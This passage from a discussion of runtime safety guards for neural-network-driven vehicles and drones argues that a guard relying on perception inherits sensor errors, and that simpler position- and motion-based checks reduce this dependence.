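These proofs assume a known state, but a camera-driven car cannot directly measure where the lane, pedestrians and other vehicles are. It must estimate their positions with a perception system, which is usually another neural network. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) considers a monitor with a learned sensor and recommends keeping learned components out of the guard itself, because they might make its behaviour unverifiable. This keeps the checking rule simple, but the rule still receives the sensor's errors, as the lane-departure warning did in Sato and colleagues' attack.

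This objection is strong, but it applies to some specifications more than others. A guard may need much less information than the policy. To prevent collisions, it needs an object's position and movement, which radar and lidar can measure without identifying the object. In the Tempe crash, a guard using only the woman's measured positions wouldn't have depended on the system's changing classification of her, though it might also have braked for harmless objects.

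Engineers can also test the guard's assumptions separately, by measuring braking performance and comparing two independent sensors, which is easier than testing every command a network might issue. Where instruments measure the relevant quantity, such as a drone's tilt or a reactor's temperature, it is better to rely on sensors and models for safety than on the network.

To enforce traffic law, a guard often has to recognise things like red lights, stopped school buses and a police officer's hand signals. If its perception system misses one, the guard won't block a dangerous command.
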